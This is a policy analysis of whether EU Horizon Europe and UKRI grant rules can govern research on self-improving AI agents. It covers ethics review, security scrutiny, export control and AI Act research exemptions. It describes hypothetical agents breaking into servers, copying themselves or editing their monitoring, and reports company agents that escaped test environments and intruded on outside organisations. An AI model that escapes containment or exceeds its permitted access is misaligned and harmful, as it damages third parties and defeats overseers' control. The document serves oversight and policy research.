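| A very strong carbon fibre for wind turbine blades | Probably, since export lists include fibres that could go into missiles | Yes | Low |
| Software that plans meals for army barracks | No | No | Low |
| A study of which messages persuade older people to hand over their savings | No | Yes | High, because fraudsters could use the findings |

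### The civil-use rule

Article 7 of the Horizon Europe Regulation requires funded research to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The Regulation sets aside about €9.5 billion for the European Defence Fund and forbids moving money between that fund and the civil programme.

According to the European Commission's *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), work intended for military use cannot get funding, but dual-use technology may qualify if its intended applications are civil. Defence companies and military organisations can take part in civil projects. The Commission gives the example of navies, which may join research on maritime surveillance because some also do search and rescue.

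The application form treats civil purpose and dual use as separate matters. Applicants declare that their project has a civil purpose and also confirm that they will follow export law if it involves dual-use items. Scientific evaluators check the civil focus when they review the proposal, and the funder can check it again during the project.

The code-rewriting, self-training and automated biology projects would all pass, because researchers only have to intend a civil use, even though a good coding agent is as useful to a defence ministry as to a bank. The rule is reasonable, since a stricter one would exclude a lot of ordinary computing research. However, researchers' intentions are a poor guide to a system whose abilities change. The self-training group's successor models might become very good at finding security holes, because that skill helps with coding tests, and the group's declaration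 of civil purpose would still be true.

### The security issues table

Under Horizon 2020, the Commission checked security only in topics it had marked as sensitive. It now checks every proposal, starting with the applicant's own answers, as Innovation Israel explains in *Security Scrutiny*.

Applicants record their answers in a security issues table, which covers EU classified information, potential misuse of results, and national security restrictions or other security concerns. The effect of a "yes" depends on the topic. In a topic marked as sensitive, applicants must also complete a longer security section, according to slides from Horizonte Europa (2023), Spain's portal for the programme, and the proposal goes straight to security scrutiny. In other topics, a "yes" may lead to scrutiny.

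Security scrutiny can end with a finding of no security concern, or with measures such as appointing a project security officer, requiring security clearance for staff or classifying some results. The security section becomes a binding part of the grant agreement, according to the template in the European Commission's *Information on security issues* (2022).

Under Article 20 of the Regulation, the funder may reject or terminate a project at any time if it breaks the security rules. Funding bodies cannot waive this article or the ones on ethics. The Commission's security directorate works with member states to investigate breaches, according to slides from FFG, Austria's research promotion agency.

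The self-training group should answer "yes" to the question on potential misuse, since criminals could use a successor to write malicious software. Scrutiny might then lead the group to restrict access to the weights or withhold some results. Both measures would make theft or criminal use harder. But the question is only about misuse of results, so it does not cover an agent attacking an outside server during the experiment.

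The Commission could use this procedure more without changing the law. Chondrogianni (2021) explains in *Horizon Europe Security Appraisal Procedure* that the Commission can mark a topic as sensitive in the work programme. If it did so for a call on autonomous agents, every proposal would undergo security scrutiny. The reviewers would still need to know something about agents, and security experts may know much more about classified documents than about agents.

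### How export control treats software and knowledge

The EU's export control law, Regulation 2021/821, applies to software and technology as well as physical goods. "Technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as a design, a manual or technical advice. Emailing a controlled file to a colleague outside the EU counts as an export, and so does letting that colleague open it on a European server.

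Most of the controls depend on a list of items in ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and the items include toxins such as ricin. None of the categories is specifically for AI, but the list does include some software, such as software specially designed to control hacking tools. National authorities issue the licences and can also require one for an unlisted item if it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

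Export controls on technology generally exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge and not for a practical aim. Publicly available software is similarly exempt. These exemptions protect open science but fit AI awkwardly. Once a group has published a model for anyone to download, sending a copy abroad normally needs no licence, even though publication spreads the model much further than an email would.

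An ordinary coding agent is probably not on the list, so the code-rewriting and self-training groups could usually share their software abroad without a licence. That could change if the self-training group specifically designed a successor to run hacking tools. The automated biology group would have to be more careful, because instructions for producing a listed toxin could be controlled technology even if the AI system wrote them.

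The law is also hard to apply to an agent that sends files itself, because it defines the exporter in an electronic transfer as the person or organisation that decides to send the software or make it available. If the self-training agent copied a controlled successor to a server outside the EU, nobody in the group would have decided to export it, though an authority might still hold the group responsible for poor safeguards.

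### New money for dual-use work

In December 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025) made exceptions to the civil-use rule. The European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that backs start-ups, may now use its Accelerator scheme to support work with potential dual-use applications, provided the work also advances civil use. The Accelerator's programme for growing companies may also fund critical defence technologies. Legislators argued that small defence companies struggle to raise money and that existing EU defence programmes did not offer direct equity investment.

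The Commission put the exceptions into practice in June 2026. Start-ups with dual-use technology, including AI, can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*. The EU also launched a €100 million funding call for growing defence companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026).

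Only companies in the EU, Ukraine or associated countries of the European Economic Area can receive the defence funding, and those controlled from elsewhere need guarantees approved under national procedures. A British start-up is therefore ineligible, even though the United Kingdom is associated to Horizon Europe.

A university group applying for an ordinary Horizon Europe grant must still meet the civil-use rule in Article 7. A start-up building a self-improving agent for both banks and armies can now apply to the Accelerator, but it must still go through ethics appraisal because the exceptions affect only Article 7.

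A separate programme called AGILE offers €115 million to small companies developing new defence products. Member states gave it final approval in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026). AGILE also supports projects that adapt civilian technology for defence, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). A company could therefore develop an agent with civil funding and later seek defence funding to adapt it.

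### The proposal for 2028 to 2034

The next programme would go further. In June 2026 the member states agreed a partial position, set out in the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), that makes "dual-use by design" a general principle. Some calls would be only for dual-use technologies, and applicants could also propose dual-use work in open calls. The European Innovation Council could run calls focused on defence, but the member states have yet to set the maximum share of its budget that these calls could use.

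The European University Association (EUA, 2026) argues that the text spreads dual-use work beyond a clearly defined part of the programme and puts the programme's civil character at risk. It would prefer clearly identified calls for dual-use work, with strong safeguards, and says that universities have strongly opposed defence-only projects in the European Innovation Council.

A study for the European Parliament's science and technology panel, however, argues that the EU should prioritise dual-use technologies in its next budget. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026), a co-author of the study says Europe is good at the science but weak at turning it into industry.

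The universities have the better case on legal certainty, since researchers can follow a rule more easily when they know which calls it applies to. The choice matters less for a self-improving agent, because neither arrangement would require anyone to examine whether the agent obeys its operators.

None of this is law yet. The Parliament's research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026, backing a budget of €200 billion rather than the Commission's proposed €175 billion. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026), before talks could start, the full Parliament still had to approve the committee's position and the member states had to agree on their own mandate, including the budget.

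### UKRI's Trusted Research and Innovation questions

UKRI has no rule limiting the research it funds to civil uses. It says in *National security and defence research* (2026) that it wants this research to contribute as much as possible to national security and defence, including through dual use. It also supports university researchers' right to decide whether to do defence research, and thinks universities should not penalise either choice.

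UKRI's security questions fall under Trusted Research and Innovation, which it defines as protecting the UK's intellectual property, sensitive research, people and infrastructure from theft, misuse and exploitation. Applicants state which areas of the National Security and Investment Act their project relates to, whom they intend to collaborate with and how, and whether they need an export licence. UK export rules treat software and knowledge much as the EU's do, partly because they developed from earlier EU law.

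UKRI's own staff assess these answers before an award. They can ask for more information, may require extra safeguards for higher-risk projects, and decide whether the project needs terms beyond the standard grant terms. If the self-training group planned to work with a foreign company, for instance, UKRI could make the grant conditional on keeping the successors' weights off that company's servers.

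UKRI expects universities to carry out appropriate checks on the organisations they work with, in both research partnerships and commercial contracts.

### The National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives the British government power to examine and block deals that could harm national security. Buyers must notify the government before they take control of certain companies in 17 sensitive areas, including AI, advanced robotics and synthetic biology. Ministers can also intervene when someone buys or licenses an asset such as intellectual property. In July 2022 they stopped a Chinese company from licensing vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester.

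A research grant is not normally a deal of this kind. UKRI uses the list of areas to identify sensitive projects, so naming an area in an application does not imply that the project needs government approval.

Regulations that ministers made under the Act in 2021 define AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret data with automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. The technology must do this to achieve a specific objective.

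A company falls within the AI area only if its research, development or production is for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. The table uses the 2021 wording of the areas. The government consulted on changes to them in 2025, so applicants should check the current wording.

| Project | AI under the definition? | Within the three purposes? |
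|---|---|---|
| Code-rewriting | Yes, since the agent interprets its test results and decides what to change | Probably not, unless the tests involve security flaws |
| Self-training | Yes, since the agent chooses data and trains a successor to improve its performance | Probably not at first, but arguably yes if the group trains successors to find security flaws |
| Automated biology | Yes, since the system interprets results and chooses the next experiment | Arguably, through advanced robotics; the project may also fall under synthetic biology |

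All three projects involve AI as the regulations define it, but the two that most resemble current self-improvement research could fall outside the Act's AI area. UKRI asks more broadly which areas a project "relates to", so a cautious group would name AI for all three. A group that read the regulations closely could defend leaving it out for those two, and UKRI's staff would then have less reason to look at them.

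### What the security checks look for

These checks are mainly designed to stop foreign buyers, hostile states and thieves from obtaining valuable research. In some Horizon Europe calls, the Commission can limit participation to particular countries and exclude foreign-controlled European companies. The Council's text for the next programme defines research security as managing three kinds of risk: the undesirable transfer of critical knowledge, for example to a foreign army; malign foreign influence on research; and the use of knowledge or technology to undermine EU values and fundamental rights.

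Suppose two British groups propose the self-training project. The first works with a company in a country that worries the government, but keeps its agent offline and has a person approve every successor. The second has no foreign partners and leaves its agent online overnight. UKRI's questions would probably draw more attention to the first group. This makes sense if the concern is technology transfer, but the second group's experiment is more likely to damage other people's computers.

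Both groups might name AI as a sensitive area. UKRI would then know that the field matters to national security, but it would not learn from the three questions whether the agent can edit its monitoring code or who can shut it down. Those details might appear in the ethics answer, which peer reviewers assess. The staff who consider extra security terms therefore work mainly from information about partners and licences.

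Security measures can still help with containment. A group that wants to stop thieves from copying a successor's weights might block large outgoing transfers, log access to the files and keep them on a separate network. These measures would also make it harder for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. But unlike a thief, the agent is already inside the network and may be using the group's own passwords, so a security plan that trusts everything inside the network would leave the agent free to act.

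## When the system changes after approval

Both funders judge a plan that researchers write before the work starts. In most fields the plan is a decent guide to what will happen. But the self-training group could follow its plan exactly for three years and still end up with a system that no reviewer considered, because the plan is to produce a more capable system.

Most of the funders' rules for changes during a project cover changes that researchers make, such as a new partner, method or research question. They fit less well when the agent changes itself.

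### How the plan binds an EU project

Annex 1 of the grant agreement describes the work and contains the group's binding promises, including those in its ethics self-assessment. The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the model contract for Horizon Europe grants, requires grant holders to carry out the project as Annex 1 describes it. If a group promised to keep its agent offline but wanted to connect it in the second year because the experiments were going slowly, it would first have to ask for an amendment, which the funder could refuse. The contract also rules out any amendment that would call the original award into question.

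This does little when the agent simply improves. Annex 1 describes an agent that trains better successors, so the group promised to deliver a better successor. The group would break the contract only if it had also promised to test or limit the successors and then failed to do so.

The funder can add obligations later, though. Under Annex 5 of the contract, projects that raise ethical issues must comply with any requirements that ethics panels set, including those that follow a check, review or audit. A panel could therefore tell the self-training group to take its agent offline in the second year. This is probably the most useful power in the EU contract for a system that changes, but someone must first decide to re-examine the project.

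### Ethics checks, reviews and audits

The University of Ljubljana describes three ways to examine a project after approval. In an ethics check, the funder's project officer or an ethics officer examines the project, sometimes with help from outside experts. An ethics review is a deeper assessment by a panel of independent experts, who may visit the site. The Commission can carry out an ethics audit when there has been a substantial breach of ethics principles, research integrity or the law.

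The Commission can begin a check or review during the project on its own initiative, even if the experts who reviewed the proposal did not ask for one.

In a project review, the funder can demand data beyond what the group has reported, call the researchers to a meeting and send experts to the laboratory. Grant holders must keep records that prove they did the work properly, in line with the accepted standards of their field, "if any". Hardly any such standards exist for self-training agents, so a group might reasonably delete old logs to save space. A reviewer in month twelve would then be unable to find out what the agent did in month nine.

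It is hard to tell how often the funder uses these powers. The Horizon 2020 figures from De Waele and colleagues show that experts rarely asked for a later check, but not whether the requested checks took place. If experts still rarely ask for one, a project with a self-training system is unlikely to be checked unless a reviewer spotted the risk at the start.

### Ethics advisors

An advisor is better placed to notice a change because the role lasts for the whole project. The University of Ljubljana distinguishes advisors from ethics mentors, who usually come from the researcher's own institution, work unpaid and do not have to report to the Commission. An advisor must be an outsider who knows both the research area and its ethics.

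The project can pay its advisor from the grant. This is normal for expert work, but it means the person who should report problems depends on the group for both fees and information. She also cannot switch off the agent herself. If she thinks it should stop, she can only tell the group and report to the funder.

The European Commission's self-assessment guide gives "AI applications involving human-machine cooperation" as an example of work that may need an advisor. A self-training agent involves almost no such cooperation, so a group that read the example literally might conclude that it did not need an advisor.

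### The duty to report

EU grant holders have two duties to report new problems. Under the model contract, they must "immediately inform" the funder and their partners of circumstances that affect the decision to award the grant or their compliance with its terms. The standard clause in ethics reports is less strict, stating that grant holders "should inform" the funder if substantial new ethics issues arise.

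Both duties leave the group to judge whether a change is important enough to report. A dangerous new ability should count as affecting the award decision, because the ethics experts cleared a proposal for a weaker system. But a group that is excited about its results may reason that a more capable successor doesn't affect the decision, since the funder chose the project to get one.

### What the EU can do about a breach

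The European Commission's model contract gives the funder four main measures for a serious breach, which can include a breach of the ethics rules.

| Measure | When the funder can use it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend payments | Serious breach, or suspicion of one | After the group has had 30 days to comment |
| Suspend the grant | Serious breach, or suspicion of one | After the group has had 30 days to comment |
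| Terminate the grant | Serious breach, or a change to the project that calls the award into question | After the group has had 30 days to comment |
| Reduce the grant | Serious breach | At final payment, when a participant leaves, or afterwards |

The size of a grant reduction depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU can also fine an organisation or exclude it from future funding. Serious failings in one grant can cost the organisation money in its other EU grants.

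The 30 days begin when the group receives the notice. If nobody opens it, it counts as received after ten days, so a suspension could take about 40 days from when the notice is sent. This is fair for a dispute about money but far too slow for an AI agent that can go wrong overnight. Stopping payments also may not stop the work, because grant holders usually receive part of the money in advance.

The grounds for these measures also fit self-improving agents badly. If the self-training group keeps every promise and its agent becomes dangerous anyway, the funder has no obvious ground for suspending the grant, because there has been no breach. It could still terminate the grant by arguing that the project has changed enough to call the award into question. A pause would be much more sensible, but to impose one the funder would probably have to arrange an ethics review and let the panel set a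 new requirement.

### UKRI's grant terms

UKRI's contract is with the university or institute, not the researcher. Under UKRI's standard terms for research grants, the organisation must make sure the project meets all ethical and legal requirements. It must also have risk management procedures for individual projects, and UKRI can ask to see them at any point. If the organisation does not meet the terms, UKRI can suspend, terminate or reclaim the grant. According to UKRI's *Meeting terms and conditions for funding*, UKRI and its councils also reserve the right to terminate at any time. Companies with Innovate UK grants have different terms.

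The organisation is also responsible for getting any necessary ethics approval. In its guidance on the terms, UKRI tells organisations to interpret ethical issues broadly, including dual use and "research of concern", but this makes no difference to the self-training project if no committee at the university has to approve it.

A university could change that on its own. In its *Policy on the governance of good research practice*, UKRI expects organisations to decide which areas of research need ethical approval, and to train staff who work in areas with no experience of it. If a university decided that experiments with self-improving agents needed approval, UKRI's terms would make getting it a condition of the grant.

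UKRI can also change its terms more easily than the EU can, because an EU amendment normally needs the agreement of both sides. UKRI may amend its standard terms, or the specific terms of a grant, at any time. New standard terms apply immediately to existing grants unless it states otherwise. UKRI used this power in October 2025 to update the terms to reflect its research security requirements. If it added a term on self-improving agents, the term would cover grants already awarded, although universities would get a reasonable time to set up any new procedures.

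### Who monitors a UKRI project

The university does most of the monitoring after approval. UKRI's guidance makes research organisations fully responsible for the "management, monitoring and control" of the work it funds. They should have procedures for considering dual-use risks "wherever and whenever they emerge", and should actively monitor research where someone has identified a potential risk, for example by calling in a group of experts in science, security and ethics. This would suit the self-training project well, but a computing department could easily miss it because it appears in the guidance on health and safety, just after a paragraph on pathogens and other harmful materials.

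UKRI mainly checks whether organisations have suitable policies and follow them. In its good practice policy, UKRI describes itself as "not a regulator" and leaves organisations to investigate allegations of research misconduct. If an organisation's systems are poor, UKRI asks it to fix them. If the organisation doesn't, UKRI can suspend grants or payments, restrict new applications and, in severe cases, terminate grants. These measures target misconduct and bad management, so an honest group at a well-run university would not normally come to UKRI's attention this way if its AI agent behaved unexpectedly.

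UKRI is not a designated body for whistleblowers, so whistleblowing law does not protect a junior researcher who takes an allegation about an agent to UKRI, unless she works there. She would do better to use her university's own procedure.

### Changes that already need approval

Both funders have stricter rules for changes in some other fields. Under the EU contract, a group may work on human embryos or embryonic stem cells only if Annex 1 includes the work or the funder has approved it in writing. UKRI's guidance requires authorisation for substantive changes to experiments on animals or people if the changes might affect the ethics of the project.

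UKRI's policy on biological misuse is the closest fit for a self-improving agent, because it also covers unplanned changes. Grant holders must notify UKRI of significant changes to their project, including increased misuse risks and new ones they did not anticipate. If an organism acquires new biological properties during a study with potential misuse risk, the researchers must consider asking the relevant authority to reapprove the work, especially if the change was unexpected and makes the organism more dangerous. UKRI also expects them to review their risk assessment regularly, for example once a year.

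| What changes during the project | Funder | What the group must do |
|---|---|---|
| Research on human embryos that was not in the plan | EU | Get written approval first |
| A different animal species, or a significantly different clinical protocol | UKRI | Get authorisation |
| An organism acquires new properties in a study with misuse risk | UKRI | Consider seeking re-approval, and report any new or increased risk |
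| A new research security risk that materially affects the project | UKRI | Get UKRI's approval for the safeguards |
| An AI agent acquires a new ability | EU and UKRI | Follow the general duties only |

UKRI does not appear to have a general term for AI equivalent to the biological policy for organisms. Computing groups must consult UKRI about major changes that may affect the progress or delivery of the research, such as adding a work package or changing the fundamental research question. An agent that improves faster than expected changes neither the work packages nor the research question, and probably helps delivery. The security term in the table might apply if a successor became valuable enough to steal, but it mainly covers partners and outside threats. EPSRC's expectation that researchers report concerns as they become apparent fits better, but it comes from the responsible innovation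 framework, not the standard grant terms.

The automated biology group would have to report more. If its system began making toxic proteins, the group would have to tell UKRI about the increased risk, but it is much less clear whether it would have to report that the system had rewritten its own methods if the proteins stayed harmless.

### An unexpected ability in month nine

Suppose the self-training group has been running its agent for nine months. The proposal predicted better scores on coding tests. A doctoral student reads the weekend logs and finds that the newest successor exploited a security hole to break into a practice server inside the cluster. Nobody trained it to do this, and it has not harmed anyone outside the project.

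Neither funder names a person who should have noticed. In the EU, whether anyone should have noticed depends on the group's self-assessment. If the group promised to test each successor offline, someone should have found the ability before the successor started work. If it promised only to "monitor the system regularly", the student has done more than the contract clearly required. In the UK, the university should monitor projects with known risks, but it may have seen no risk in a project without human participants.

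The student tells her supervisor, who has to decide who else should know. With an EU grant, he should tell the funder, since this is a substantial new ethics issue, and there is a good argument that he must do so immediately. He should also tell his consortium partners and, if the project has an ethics advisor, she should be among the first to know. With a UKRI grant, he should tell the university, which is accountable for the project. The duty to tell UKRI is much weaker, because the project is on schedule and its research question hasn't changed. A careful supervisor would call EPSRC anyway, but it would be hard to show that a supervisor who only mentioned the result in his next paper, as an interesting finding, had broken a grant term.

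The supervisor and the people who run the cluster can stop the agent that morning, and the university can order the supervisor to stop it. The funders can only act through the grant, and they may not hear about the problem for weeks. UKRI could threaten to terminate the grant immediately, which would probably be enough to make a university act. The EU could ask the group to pause voluntarily while the EU arranged a review, and most groups would presumably agree. But a group that refused could keep running its agent for at least a month before a formal suspension took effect, and the EU might not find grounds to suspend the grant.

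In both systems, the duty to report is clearest after damage has happened. If the successor had broken into a company's server, the group might have broken the law, which would affect its compliance with the EU grant and oblige it to inform the funder immediately. The EU could also start suspending the grant if it suspected a serious breach. UKRI's terms require organisations to report breaches of relevant legislation as soon as they know of them. Its list covers laws on matters such as export control and national security but not computer crime, though the list is not exhaustive.

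### An example of a condition

A grant condition could remove much of this uncertainty by defining "significant change" in advance. The wording and numbers below are invented for illustration.

> Before each successor goes online, the group will test it without an internet connection. The group will pause the experiment if the successor:
>
> - scores at least 10 percentage points higher on the project's coding tests than the last approved version
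> - solves at least three more of 20 fixed security tasks than the last approved version
> - copies itself to another machine, or breaks a written restriction, in any test.
>
> The group will inform the university and the funder within one working day. The successor may go online only after a named expert from outside the group has approved it in writing. The cluster's administrators will block internet access for any successor without a test record or a required approval.

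Each new version is compared with the last approved one because a group that compared each version only with the one before it might never pause, even if ten small gains added up to a large one. The first trigger is a big jump in general coding skill, which is a reasonable time to look for abilities that nobody thought to test for. The pauses would not be very frequent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best score rose by 30 points over 80 rounds, so this trigger would have paused that experiment about three times.

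The condition could still miss a successor that does badly on a test and much better once it is online, so the group would also need to monitor it while it works. A successor might complete three extra tasks by luck, so the group should repeat the tests before drawing conclusions from a small difference. It would also need to replace the security tasks if successors started training on them.

Neither funder would need a new law to use such a condition. An EU ethics panel could require it during an assessment or after a later review, and UKRI could include it in the specific terms of a grant. The group could also volunteer it in its EU self-assessment.

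## Whether the existing rules are enough

The existing Horizon Europe and UKRI rules are adequate for self-improving agents only if researchers work on these agents using the two funders' grants and the questions on the form bring out the risks. Reviewers must also be able to judge the answers, and the funder must be able to act on what it learns.

All four conditions have to hold for the same project, so modest doubts about each add up. Suppose that half of the risky experiments run on these grants, that the questions reveal the main risk in half of those, that reviewers judge 70% of the answers correctly, and that the funder acts in time in 80% of cases. The rules would then work as intended for 14% of risky experiments. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If a better question revealed the main risk 90% of the time, the figure would rise to about 25%. Even perfect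 forms, reviewers and sanctions could not raise it above 50%, because the other half of the experiments would never go through the process.

### How much of the research runs on these grants

Public grants pay for this kind of work. Canadian funders supported the Darwin Gödel Machine, and UKRI lists agentic AI among the areas it wants to invest in. The self-training project needs a computing cluster, which few university groups could afford without a grant or company funding. Academics also publish their methods, so dozens of other projects can copy a bad practice from one funded project.

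The worst known incidents happened in companies that don't need a grant. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed login details it believed were within the scope of the test. Google's main AI laboratory has its headquarters in London, but UKRI's questions do not apply to work it funds itself.

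Some experiments are also cheap enough to run without the funders' money. The Bristol agent's 15 rounds of self-improvement cost about $7,000, which a group could find in a departmental budget. Somebody with a good graphics card and a downloaded model could try a smaller version at home.

| Who pays | Do the two funders' application questions apply? | What may apply instead |
|---|---|---|
| A company, from its own money | No | The company's safety policy, and the AI Act in some cases |
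| A university, from its block grant | No | UKRI's general conditions, its biology policy and the university's own rules |
| The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | No | ARIA's own contract |
| A national funder in another country | No | That funder's rules |
| Nobody, using an open model | No | Ordinary law, and university rules if the person works at one |

ARIA is the most interesting of these because it is also a British public funder. Parliament set it up outside UKRI to back ambitious research with a high risk of failure, and exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act. It has funded teams that build "AI scientists", systems that design and run experiments. A group proposing a project like the automated biology one could therefore apply to ARIA without filling in UKRI's form.

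The premise is true of much academic research but not of the most advanced work, so the funders' rules cannot be enough on their own. They are still useful, since a university experiment can damage someone's server too.

### Grants that already pay for related work

Both funders have paid for research similar to the test projects. The European Research Council supports Deep Learning 2.0, a project led by Frank Hutter at the University of Freiburg that automates the design of neural networks and the choice of training settings. In this field, a search procedure does work that engineers used to do by hand. Deep Learning 2.0 is milder than the code-rewriting project because people write the search procedure and no agent decides to change it.

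In the UK, the biology council that is now part of UKRI funded Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with laboratory equipment. Its results appeared in 2009. Adam chose its own next experiment, as the automated biology system would, but did not revise its methods.

The public records contain little information about the ethics of such projects. CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, lists a project's aims, budget and partners but not its ethics self-assessment, and the Horizon Europe Regulation keeps the content of ethics reviews confidential. UKRI's Gateway to Research publishes summaries and outputs but not the applicant's answer on responsible innovation. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a reviewer asked about containment and got a good answer, or whether nobody raised it.

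Neither defenders nor critics of the rules can cite a self-improving agent as evidence, whether one that review made safer or one that it missed. The funders could settle the matter without naming anyone by reading a few years of AI proposals and counting how many described an agent that changes itself, and how many of those said who could stop it.

### What the questions bring out

The case for the general questions got stronger in 2026. EU applicants must discuss all foreseeable ethics issues, and after three leading companies disclosed break-ins by their own agents, a group working on self-training AI could hardly call such a break-in unforeseeable. The same wording therefore requires more of applicants than it did in 2021, which is how a general rule should work.

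A duty to discuss foreseeable issues only helps if the applicant thinks of them. Many Horizon 2020 applicants overlooked issues even when the form included direct questions about them. The best-known incidents took place during cybersecurity tests, so the publicity may also mislead a group whose agent only collects training data into believing that the incidents have nothing to do with its work.

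The general questions are good enough for applicants who follow AI safety news, but they probably fail for a fair number of the others, who are the most important to reach.

### What reviewers can judge

UKRI's peer reviewers often build agents themselves, and the EU can call on independent ethics experts and refer difficult cases to a full panel. A reviewer needs to check whether the monitoring runs on a separate machine, whether someone can cut the connection at night and whether the group has said when it will stop. Most computer scientists could do this with a short list, and it does not require predicting what the tenth successor will do.

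Whether ethics reviewers have enough expertise is a long-standing worry. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, reported in *Looking before we leap* (2022) that many research ethics committees lacked the resources, expertise and training to deal with the risks of AI. The report predates the current generation of agents and covers committees in universities and companies, not grant review panels. It is still relevant to UKRI, which leaves detailed ethical scrutiny to the universities.

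Containment can fail even when experts design it. OpenAI's engineers knew far more about their test environments than any reviewer could learn from a proposal, but their agents still escaped. A reviewer who reads that an agent "will run in a sandbox" cannot know whether the sandbox will contain it.

Reviewers can judge from a proposal whether a plan has several independent safeguards, but not whether each one works. That is a reason to set conditions such as an outside security test before the first run, which would provide evidence that the proposal cannot.

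### Whether the funder can act in time

Funders have the most power before they sign the grant, when the group wants the money and the experiment has not started. At that point, an EU panel or UKRI can insist on almost any reasonable safeguard. After signing, a polite request from a project officer will often be enough, because researchers depend on these funders for their next grant.

After the award, the funder is too slow and too removed from the project to respond to an incident in time. The OpenAI incident unfolded over days, but the EU needs at least a month to suspend a grant, and it cannot start until it hears about the problem. The independent experts who advise the Commission on the AI Act fear that many incidents at leading laboratories go unreported, and there is no obvious reason to expect universities to report theirs more reliably.

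The funder can therefore shape an experiment well, but if the experiment starts going wrong, the funder can't stop it and can only have made sure beforehand that someone in the laboratory will stop it.

### The AI Act's research exemptions

The EU's AI Act could fill some of these gaps, because it applies regardless of who funds the work. But Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces them along with the Act's explanatory recitals.

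Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if they are "specifically developed" and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. This exemption can last for a system's whole life because it depends on what the system is for. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development only until the system is placed on the market or put into service, and it does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

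Legislators included the exemptions to protect freedom of science. Under recital 25, exempt research must still follow "recognised ethical and professional standards". For most fields, it is sensible to govern laboratory research through research ethics rather than product law. But hardly any recognised standards exist for self-improving agents, so the Act leaves this research to an ethics system that does not yet have a way to govern it.

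*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) analyses how the Act applies to systems that developers use only in-house, including those that help to build their successors. Pistillo reads the first exemption narrowly because the words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that a developer must have built the system for science and use it for nothing else. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which only the second exemption protects.

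The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows two tests, scale and purpose, from the EU's chemicals law. Under the scale test, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and in laboratory quantities, which for chemicals means less than a tonne a year. Under the purpose test, deliberately training a flawed model to study its flaws would be scientific research, while finding ways to use graphics processors more efficiently would be product-oriented.

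Pistillo draws the comparison cautiously. Scale alone can't show that a project isn't scientific, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a general discovery about learning may end up in next year's product. He concludes that the Act's application to in-house systems remains an open question.

Pistillo suggests that product-oriented research could include any work aimed at enhancing AI capabilities or the training process. That would cover the university groups working on code-rewriting and self-training, even if they never intend to sell anything. They would then have to rely on the second exemption, which ends when a system goes into service. Pistillo also argues that in-house use can count as putting a system into service. If so, the self-training group might lose the exemption at the end of the first round, when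 the first successor starts training the next one.

| Project | Exempt as scientific research? | Exempt as work before release or use? |
|---|---|---|
| Code-rewriting | Probably, unless improving an agent counts as product-oriented | Probably, at least until the group puts a version to use outside the experiment |
| Self-training | Doubtful on Pistillo's tests, since live internet access is hardly a controlled condition | Arguable, since each successor goes to work |
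| Automated biology | Probably, if the group wants knowledge and has no product in mind | Arguable, for the same reason |

Many academic agents also run on rented commercial models, which were not developed specifically for science. Pistillo thinks the word "or" in "AI systems or AI models" might let an agent qualify even if the model inside it does not, but this too is unsettled.

Collaboration and publication make the exemption less secure. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) calls it very narrow and warns that researchers may struggle to tell when their work is no longer exempt, especially in partnerships with private companies. Horizon Europe encourages such partnerships. The exemption does not cover making a system available on the EU market, and the paper warns that it might not cover uploading models and code either. This is less of a concern for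 systems released under open-source licences, which the Act mostly leaves out unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties.

The self-training group could argue that the exception for real-world testing doesn't cover its experiment, even though the exception seems to cover an agent on the live internet. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act, and the group isn't checking conformity.

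Losing an exemption from the Act would have a limited effect. The duty to assess and reduce serious risks falls on developers of the most powerful models, which would probably not include a university building a small successor model. A group could spend weeks establishing that the Act applies to its project and then find that it requires very little.

### The dispute over laboratory tests

The summer's incidents brought these questions into active dispute. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that the Commission's first requests to developers of advanced models cover topics including security and whether models run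 in environments they cannot break out of. A funder would need similar information about the code-rewriting project.

Some lawyers think the AI Office has no power to pursue these cases, because both companies were still testing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that an agent has gone into service because it escaped. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Both statements appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

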